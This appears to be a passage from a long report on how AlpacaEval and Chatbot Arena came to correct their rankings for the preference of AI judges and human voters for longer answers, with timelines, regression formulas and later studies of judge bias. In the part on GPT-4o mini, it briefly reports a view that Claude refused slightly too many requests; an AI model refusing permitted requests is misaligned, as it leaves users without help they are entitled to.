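Reusing the stored verdicts saved a modest amount of money. An evaluation cost less than $10 and took under three minutes, so judging 100 models again would have cost at most about $1,000. Producing the answers again would have been harder because it required access to every model and its developer's exact settings. With the stored verdicts, anybody could also apply a new formula to the entire leaderboard at no cost and see the resulting ranking at once. Only the prompt test required new answers and verdicts. OpenAI and Together AI, a company that hosts open models, donated credits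 for this kind of work.

The open files also let Teortaxes, Duong and Galambosi work out alternative scores without the maintainers' permission or private data. Their proposals gave the maintainers two competing methods to test, and Galambosi later helped build the one they adopted.

Chatbot Arena gave the team a way to tell whether a correction had improved the ranking, which they had lacked in 2023. Their human data then came from 16 crowd workers, whose own preference for long answers they had come to doubt. By March 2024 the leaderboard shared 38 models with the Arena, whose votes came from a different, much larger group. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena's, which left some room for improvement. Arena voters may also favour longer answers, but the maintainers could now see whether a correction raised or lowered that correlation.

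## How long the delay was, on AlpacaEval and on other leaderboards

AlpacaEval's developers corrected its default score 295 days after they first reported that AI judges prefer longer answers, and 47 days after someone first proposed a fix. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, took longer to publish a ranking adjusted for length, and even longer to make that ranking the default.

### Four starting dates

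Every interval in this table ends on 12 March 2024, the day the length-controlled win rate became the default.

| Starting event | Date | Days | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AlpacaFarm paper reports a preference for longer outputs | 22 May 2023 | 295 | How long the developers knew of the preference before correcting for it |
| The MT-Bench paper names verbosity bias and tests for it | 9 June 2023 | 277 | How long researchers had a test that separates the bias from quality |
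| AlpacaEval 2.0 becomes the default | 3 January 2024 | 69 | How long the 2.0 leaderboard ranked models by the raw score |
| Teortaxes posts a length-normalised version | 25 January 2024 | 47 | How long the maintainers took once a usable formula was public |

The longest interval is also roughly the leaderboard's age. AlpacaEval's maintainers date the project to May 2023 in the citation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, so visitors had seen rankings without a length correction for 286 to 316 days.

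AlpacaFarm had found nearly the same preference for longer answers in people as in AI judges, and GPT-4 had mostly passed the MT-Bench padding test. Someone who read only those two papers in June 2023 could reasonably have decided that a leaderboard with GPT-4 as its judge needed no correction, so it would be unfair to say that the team spent the 295 days ignoring a proven fault. The more worrying evidence came from the scores given to whole models, which Wang's team published in June and Ivison's team in November. Counting from November, the delay was between 103 and 132 days.

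The 69-day figure understates the delay because it counts from the release of version 2.0. That version had a new judge and a new baseline, but the same people ran it and its scoring still did not correct for length. If the count restarted with every version, any leaderboard could shorten its measured delay by releasing a new one.

The 47 days are the best measure of how fast the maintainers worked once they had a proposal.

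### Seven months without a major update

The README's list of major updates has two entries for 19 June 2023 and no more until 2 January 2024, a gap of 197 days, or two thirds of the 295-day delay. The 2 January entry is about support for Microsoft's Azure service, and AlpacaEval 2.0 followed a day later.

Other groups kept publishing evidence of the bias during those months. The maintainers' list of major changes includes none to how the leaderboard treated length, though they may have made smaller changes that they didn't list. Most of the delay passed before work on the correction began.

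### When people began to use the corrected score

Visitors to the website saw the new default on 12 March, but people who ran the evaluation themselves had to upgrade their software to get it. Older copies still produced the raw win rate under the name AlpacaEval 2.0.

Papers from before the change also kept their raw figures. For example, Yuan's team reported a raw win rate for its self-rewarding model in January 2024, and readers can't compare it directly with a length-controlled figure from later that year.

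The maintainers updated their documentation unevenly. The later README opens with the length-controlled win rate and gives a separate citation for researchers who use the corrected score. Further down, its sample leaderboard still has the raw scores from AlpacaEval 1.0, with no column for length. The section on limitations describes the length bias as only "partially mitigated".

In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, used AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking when it compared AlpacaEval with the Arena in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. On 28 August 2024, 169 days after AlpacaEval changed its default, LMSYS published its own adjustment in *Does style matter?* (2024), which cites the AlpacaEval paper as a recent use of the technique and shows AlpacaEval's length formula beside LMSYS's.

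### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena uses human voters, so it has no AI judge to correct, and the voters' preference for long answers is part of what the site measures. LMSYS used an adjustment called style control to separate the effect of an answer's substance from the effect of its presentation.

The Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a single strength and predicts each result from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for the way the two answers look:

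probability that answer A wins = logistic(strength of model A − strength of model B + style terms)

There are four style terms: one for length in tokens and three for Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headers, bold text and lists. Each term multiplies a coefficient by the difference between the two answers. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

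and the program then normalises it, so that the coefficients for length, headers, bold text and lists are comparable.

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both 20-token gaps the same, because it divides the difference by a standard deviation that is the same for all of a model's answers.

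As on AlpacaEval, the length coefficient rises if models tend to win more often when they write more than their opponents. The regression estimates all the coefficients together, and the ranking then uses only the models' strengths.

LMSYS fitted one length coefficient for the whole Arena, while AlpacaEval fits one for each model. A shared coefficient assumes that voters reward length equally for every model, which may be wrong for some. But it should also be harder to manipulate, because each model's battles have little influence on it. AlpacaEval's separate coefficients needed a safeguard against developers who truncate their weak answers.

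These are the coefficients that LMSYS reported for different sets of controls:

| Controls in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation has a logistic(0.249), or about 56%, chance of winning. That advantage is worth about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale. Having one standard deviation more lists raises the chance of winning only to about 51%.

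Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by more than two thirds, while adding Markdown hardly changes the coefficient for length. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

### How the ranking changed

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
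|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five of these models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 mini, had tied for sixth place in the ordinary ranking. With both controls, they ranged from fourth to eighteenth.

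LMSYS's summary lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth in the overall ranking. On the Arena's harder prompts, it rose from fourth to third, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Controlling for Markdown alone changed Claude 3 Opus's rating much more than controlling for length alone, even though length has by far the larger coefficient. The change in a model's rating depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's answers differ from its opponents'. A model that writes answers of ordinary length with very little formatting therefore gains more from the Markdown control. Without length in the regression, the Markdown terms also pick up some of the effect of length.

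The adjustment has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of the model's reasoning to length. The group planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

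### When style control became the default

AlpacaEval published its corrected score and made it the default on the same day. Chatbot Arena did these things months apart.

At first, style control was an alternative to the ordinary ranking. A third-party copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face still shows the style-controlled rank in a second column. The copy dates from 2025 at the earliest, because it includes a version of Grok 3 dated 24 February. That model was first in the ordinary ranking and third with style control.

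The default had apparently changed by 26 August 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the maintainers returned their leaderboard for search-based models to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores that day because style affected votes differently there. They would probably not have needed this exception if ordinary scores had been the default elsewhere.

An older copy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, begins on 14 July 2025. It includes technical changes such as a new way to calculate confidence intervals, but not a switch to style control, so the switch probably came before that date. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* says a redesigned site launched on 27 May 2025. The launch would have been a convenient time to make the switch, but LMArena doesn't connect the two.

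These dates allow a comparison of the two leaderboards:

| Interval | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to a published correction | 286 to 316 days | 483 days |
| From AlpacaFarm's finding to a published correction | 295 days | 464 days |
| From a published correction to a new default | 0 days | Probably 180 to 320 days |

The launch date used here for Chatbot Arena is 3 May 2023, when LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) was published, about a week after voting opened. AlpacaFarm's finding is a fair starting point for measuring the delay on both leaderboards because it covered human as well as AI judges. By these dates, Chatbot Arena took more than twice as long as AlpacaEval to make an adjusted ranking its main one.

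### Why MT-Bench is harder to correct

Style control applies to the Arena's votes, not to the grades on MT-Bench, where verbosity bias got its name. The AlpacaEval regression would not transfer easily either, because it uses the length of a baseline model's answers as the standard, and MT-Bench has no baseline. Length-controlled grading would require choosing a standard length for every question, such as the average length of all models' answers, and the corrected grades would depend on that choice.

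MT-Bench also provides much less data to fit, with 160 grades per model compared with 805 verdicts on AlpacaEval. Other things being equal, an estimate of the length effect from a single model's grades would have about 2.2 times as much sampling error as one from AlpacaEval. Strong models' grades also have little room to vary, since GPT-4 averaged above nine out of ten.

Arena-Hard also uses an AI judge. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes it as a fixed set of 500 items with no human labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had claimed that training on Arena data could improve a model's performance by 112%. LMArena objected that this figure came from an experiment on Arena-Hard and therefore showed nothing about the Arena itself. Length corrections may not carry over between the two either, because the Arena's coefficients describe how its voters react to long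 answers, and an AI judge may react more strongly or more weakly.

### Testing explanations for the delay

There are five plausible explanations for AlpacaEval's delay, but only one comes from the people involved as a reason for leaving length uncorrected.

| Explanation | Evidence from participants |
|---|---|
| The maintainers thought the preference was legitimate | Documented: Dubois and colleagues give it as their reason |
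| There were too few maintainers | Partly documented: they said they lacked the resources to verify every entry, but did not connect this to length |
| Nobody had a method | Inferred |
| There was no yardstick to test a correction against | Inferred |
| The maintainers had little incentive to act | Inferred from the timing |

The argument that judges should share people's taste for length is much stronger on Chatbot Arena, which measures people's preferences. LMSYS wrote that an effect of style on the ranking "makes sense" from the perspective of human preference. If this belief delays a correction, the Arena should have taken longer than AlpacaEval to adopt one, and it did. The search leaderboard also fits this explanation, since its maintainers withdrew style control 20 days after the leaderboard opened because they were unsure what the style effects meant in that setting.

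But the belief can't explain the whole delay on AlpacaEval. The maintainers had doubts about the crowd workers' preference for long answers, and they still made no corrections until outsiders had proposed some.

#### Awkward results at the top

The belief also does not explain the timing of the corrections. On both leaderboards, the correction came shortly after a result that many people found hard to accept. Snorkel AI announced its small model's second place 48 days before AlpacaEval changed its default. On the Arena, the surprising result was that of GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Its version is dated 18 July 2024, 41 days before LMSYS published style control.

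Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* observed that nobody would expect a model like GPT-4o mini near the top three in a test of peak ability. Based on some of the battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it described GPT-4o mini's style as distinctive and full of lists and line breaks. It also judged that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for lists but not for refusals, so it could explain only part of the gap between the two models.

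LMSYS opened its August post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. This is good evidence that the odd ranking prompted the work, or at least shaped how LMSYS presented it. For AlpacaEval, the evidence is Snorkel AI's own request for a correction. The two similar intervals could still be a coincidence, and neither team wrote that embarrassment made it act. But weak incentives explain the timing better than the other explanations do. A maintainer has little reason to correct a mild bias until it produces a ranking that people refuse to believe.

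#### A known technique and a working routine

A lack of statistical knowledge is the least convincing explanation for the delay. AlpacaEval's correction relied on established methods, and LMSYS called its own approach a standard technique in statistics. LMSYS already computed Arena ratings with a logistic regression, so controlling for length meant adding one more variable. It also had the text of the answers, so it could count their tokens.

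Having a tested routine seems to make later corrections faster. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. Other leaderboards could also use style control, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in its ranking method.

The clearest case is from March 2026, when Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. The maintainers found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. According to Arena, the maintainers added a variable for each bias before they began counting the votes on 12 May, so no public ranking included the new votes without the correction.

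That took at most about ten weeks from the start of the experiment, compared with 483 days for length. Besides the method, the two cases differed in that nobody had yet gained a high rank from the new votes, so correcting them took nothing away from any developer. Correcting an existing leaderboard changes the ranks of models that people have already advertised, as it did with Snorkel's.

#### Checking a correction against something better

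In early 2024, AlpacaEval's maintainers could compare their leaderboard against Chatbot Arena. LMSYS had no larger collection of human votes to compare the Arena against, but still published a correction, called style control. This shows that a leaderboard can be corrected without an outside reference.

A lack of evidence about which ranking is better may delay the decision to put the corrected one first. AlpacaEval's maintainers had evidence that their new score agreed better with people, and they changed the default at once. LMSYS could show that style control changed the ranking, but could not tell from the ordinary votes which ranking was better. It offered both and waited at least 180 days before putting the corrected one first. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that LMSYS was reluctant to adjust the votes its site was built on.

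#### The size of the team

Lack of time does not seem to fully explain AlpacaEval's delay. Its maintainers were short of time and could not verify every model, but verification has little to do with scoring. The length-control regression could also reuse stored verdicts, and outsiders did some of the work.

Team size is less convincing as the main cause because the Arena was slower than AlpacaEval, even though its paper has eleven authors, compared with eight for AlpacaEval and four for the length-controlled score. However, author lists are a poor guide to who maintains a website, and LMSYS was also asking for volunteers to help with style control. AlpacaEval's 197 days without a major update would fit equally well with a small team busy with other research or a team that did not consider length urgent.

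## Whether the correction held, and how judges treat length now

The length-controlled win rate made AlpacaEval much harder to game with long answers, and a second research group later confirmed this using its own answers. The correction may also have made the ranking more accurate, but that is less certain. The main evidence is a closer match with Chatbot Arena, whose voters may also favor longer answers.

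### What the match with Chatbot Arena can show

The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on only 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.87 to 0.97 for the first correlation and about 0.96 to 0.99 for the second, so they overlap slightly. Dubois and colleagues got a p-value of 0.06 when they compared the corrected score with MT-Bench, which shared 34 models with the Arena, but they still write that the correlation increased "significantly".

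The voters' own preference for length is a bigger problem than the sample size. LMSYS's style-control analysis later found that between equally strong models, the longer answer tended to win the vote. If voters and the judge both favour length, removing the judge's preference could have moved AlpacaEval's ranking away from the Arena's. The ranking moved closer instead, probably because the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

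That still doesn't show that the correction was the right size. Suppose 100 extra words are worth five points with the judge and two with voters. The raw score then gives three points too many by the voters' standard, and a score with no credit for length gives two too few. The second score will match the Arena better, even though it removes more than the difference between judge and voters. The best match of all would come from removing only three of the five points, and that score would still reward padding as much as voters do. (The numbers are invented.)

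Dubois and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call the Arena only a "silver standard" and use it because it was the largest public collection of human judgments. That is a fair reason, but the 0.98 correlation only measures how closely the corrected ranking matches that of Arena voters, which may differ from a ranking by quality. A cleaner test would use Arena ratings adjusted for length, which LMSYS didn't publish until August 2024.

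Dubois and colleagues also ran a check in the paper that didn't involve voters. They replaced the judge with Claude 3 Opus and then with Mistral Large, and both ranked five models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo had. Mistral Large scored 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged it, so the choice of judge affected the scores more than the order. The test was an easy one because it included only five models, of quite different strength.

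### One model at five lengths

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, provide a test of the correction that needs no human votes. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions five times, each time within a different word range. They then scored each set against the usual baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 364 words.

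| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Over the first four rows, the raw win rate varies by about 50 points and the corrected rate by about 10. This agrees well with the prompt test that Dubois's team ran on the same model.

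The last row is odd. Between the 700-word answers and the longest ones, the raw score fell by only four points, but the corrected score fell by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. The regression may also be less reliable here, because nearly all of these answers must have been longer than the baseline's, leaving hardly any pairs of equal length from which to estimate a win rate at equal length.

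Weaker models could also still gain by writing more. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its raw score from 15.7% to 24.4% and its corrected score from 25.3% to 30.3%. That corrected score was level with that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under its ordinary prompt. Length control also offers little protection against other kinds of manipulation, and researchers later obtained high corrected scores with useless answers.

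### When longer answers are better

A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful, and the correction can then take away credit the model deserved. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare two models as if their answers were equally long.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the good reasons for preferring a longer answer from the bad ones. They assume that a judge's view of an answer has two parts:

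quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It includes qualities such as correctness and consistency, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The team measured it by conditional entropy, which is high when a text contains a lot that the question doesn't predict. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but adds no information.

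To test the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo write answers with deliberate faults, such as contradictions, flawed logic or insults, while keeping the information mass roughly constant. Both these answers and ordinary answers pasted three times in a row won far fewer than half of their comparisons with ordinary ones. To test the second part, they asked only that answers be concise or detailed. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge therefore seems to reward information, and length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more of it. This fits the 2023 finding that GPT-4 could avoid favoring answers padded with a repeated list and still prefer long answers.

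The experiments show that both parts affect the verdict, but not that their effects simply add up. Nor do they establish that entropy measures anything a reader wants, since an irrelevant digression can also have high entropy.

The most awkward result for length control came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 70.2%, and people also preferred the new answers in 66.7% of comparisons with the baseline. But the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, so the correction removed the entire gain.

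### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues proposed AdapAlpaca, a variant that matches answer lengths before judging. It uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers as baselines. If a model writes 450 words, the judge compares its answer with the baseline answer of 400 to 600 words.

One example is a question about whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer of roughly 600 words to the much shorter baseline answer usually used, while people preferred the baseline. When the baseline answer was about as long as the model's, GPT-4 Turbo and people agreed.

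For a larger comparison, 25 researchers and other professionals from the tech industry voted on the same pairs as the judge, with five people assigned to each pair. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three prompts:

| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, same-length baseline | Judge, same-length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
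| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

When responses were matched for length, the judge's result was within about a point of the human result each time. Hu and colleagues also conclude that the length-controlled win rate agrees poorly with human judgments, because it differs from the first column by 16 points on average.

That comparison makes the correction look worse than it is. The length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal length, so it is better compared with human votes on answers of similar length. Measured against those votes, the correction cut the average error in the judge's win rate from about 12 points to about 6.

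The team repeated the study with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5-72B, and the results were less favourable. For Qwen, the corrected score was again closer than the raw score to human votes on answers of similar length under both prompts that asked for detail. For Llama, it was closer under the plain request for detail (off by 3 points, against 9 for the raw score) but less accurate when the prompt also asked for relevance and logic (off by 9 points, against 5). For concise answers from either model, the corrected score was far too high. People preferred Llama's concise answers in 7% of comparisons and Qwen's in 9%, while the corrected scores were 26% and 31%. The raw win rates of 11% and 13% were much closer.

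Length control therefore seems to work better on long answers than on very short ones. The matching is also rough for short answers, because a 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers had a win rate below 30% against its own answers from the shortest range, so some of the human preference for length may remain in these figures. The team acknowledges that rewriting an answer to fit a range can also change its quality.

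Hu and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025.

### Two measurements from 2026

All these experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as the judge. Two studies from 2026 measured length preferences in newer judges, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) measured verbosity bias in five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers and a second version of each that was meant to be longer without adding any facts. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so choosing 70% long and 30% short gives +0.40.

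In June, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported on 21 judges, including those five, in *Reliability without Validity*. Across 2,391 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench, the highest Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was 0.0103.

| Judge | Soumik: score on expanded answers | Norman and colleagues: correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
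| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlation would equal Soumik's score if every pair had a length gap of the same size and the judge never declared a tie, so the two units differ less than they seem to. Under those conditions, a correlation of 0.01 would mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 50.5% of pairs.

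The two columns can't be compared because their answer pairs differ. The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs should differ in little except length. The MT-Bench answers come from different models and also differ in quality, so if the longer ones are often worse, a judge can favour length without any visible correlation. Soumik also asked the judges for a verdict with reasons, whereas Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

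Each study also has its own problems. With 50 pairs, the standard error of Soumik's score can be as large as 0.14. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too strong to be chance, but Claude's −0.12 comes from a net difference of six pairs, and its true value could easily be zero. In 16 of the pairs, about a third, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the longer answer in them wasn't the padded one.

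The direction of the preference also changed with the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude's score went from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. Claude's negative score therefore doesn't show that it prefers short answers, just as no single number described GPT-4's preference in 2023.

The June correlations are suspiciously small. Even if verdicts were unrelated to length, correlations on 2,391 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.02, so chance alone would put about half of all judges further than 0.014 from zero. None of the 21 was that far from zero. They all judged the same pairs, so their errors are related and the result is less unlikely than it looks. But the calculation may also have cancelled a real preference for long answers. The study presented each pair in both orders, and if the program switched the verdict back to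 the original order but not the length difference, the preference would average out to zero. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let others check this.

They also warn against generalising from one prompt and one benchmark, although they recommend giving verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges of this kind. Soumik's results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a good reason to keep controlling for length. The judges could tell padding from substance when the difference was large enough. In 25 further pairs, one answer was a complete reply of about 485 words and the other was the same reply cut to about 180. The judges chose the complete reply at least 88% of the time.

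Soumik found an even stronger preference for formatting. Given the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five judges favoured Markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time. AlpacaEval's correction has no term for formatting, though Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include one, for example for lists.

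### Length in training data

AlpacaEval's maintainers could recalculate every score on the leaderboard in an afternoon, but a model that has learned to write long answers will keep writing them until someone retrains it. The data it was trained on may also be used to train the next model.

Hu and colleagues found that in 14 widely used preference datasets on Hugging Face, the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten popular reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Training a chatbot with one of these models will probably make its answers longer, as Singhal's team had found in 2023.

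These findings don't establish that the judges of 2023 caused the problem. Hu's team blames human annotators, who may prefer detail when they label data. That can't be the whole explanation, because people didn't label all the datasets. In one, the labels come from a reward model that the AlpacaFarm team trained on human preferences. In another, the curators replaced the preferred answers with text by GPT-4, so any extra length comes from GPT-4 and not from whoever compared the answers. As with AlpacaEval's own data, some of the longer answers were probably better.

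Zephyr-Beta 7B, for example, was trained on a version of UltraFeedback, one of the 14 datasets. In the comparison by Ivison's team, the model's answers were about two and a half times as long as GPT-4's. The dataset is a plausible cause, though nobody has shown how much of the length comes from it.

For Tülu 2, the family of models from Ivison's team, Hu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from preference training remained once lengths matched:

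| Model size | Gain with the usual baseline | Gain with a same-length baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained. The fractions are rough because the two baselines are not equally hard to beat. Still, preference training had clearly done more than make these models wordier, even though their answers became about 40% longer.

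### AlpacaEval in September 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a Google study published in September, used it as one of three benchmarks, chosen because they are so common in work on training chatbots. The study used the same 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo baseline from November 2023, but tested ten newer models with four newer judges.

Ayyagari used the raw win rate two and a half years after the length-controlled one became the default. The choice makes sense because the study tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again, and length control doesn't change individual verdicts. The choice also means that "AlpacaEval 2" in a 2026 paper can refer to either score, so readers have to check which.

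The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict between two identical runs about 5% of the time, which had little effect on the overall ranking. The limited number of questions caused more uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, between four and six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to rank with the available data. A rise of one or two places after a correction may therefore not be meaningful.

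Length still affected some results. Ayyagari tested 15 expectations about which of two models would score higher, some of them based on which model its maker sells as the stronger. Every judge's scores contradicted the same two expectations, and one of those two results depended on answer length. In another case, two judges favored different models, but they agreed after one of two adjustments for length.

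Ayyagari generated new answers and ran other judges on them, which takes only the published instructions and the stored baseline answers. Anyone can use the benchmark this way even if nobody updates the website, so none of this shows that the Stanford team still maintains the leaderboard.
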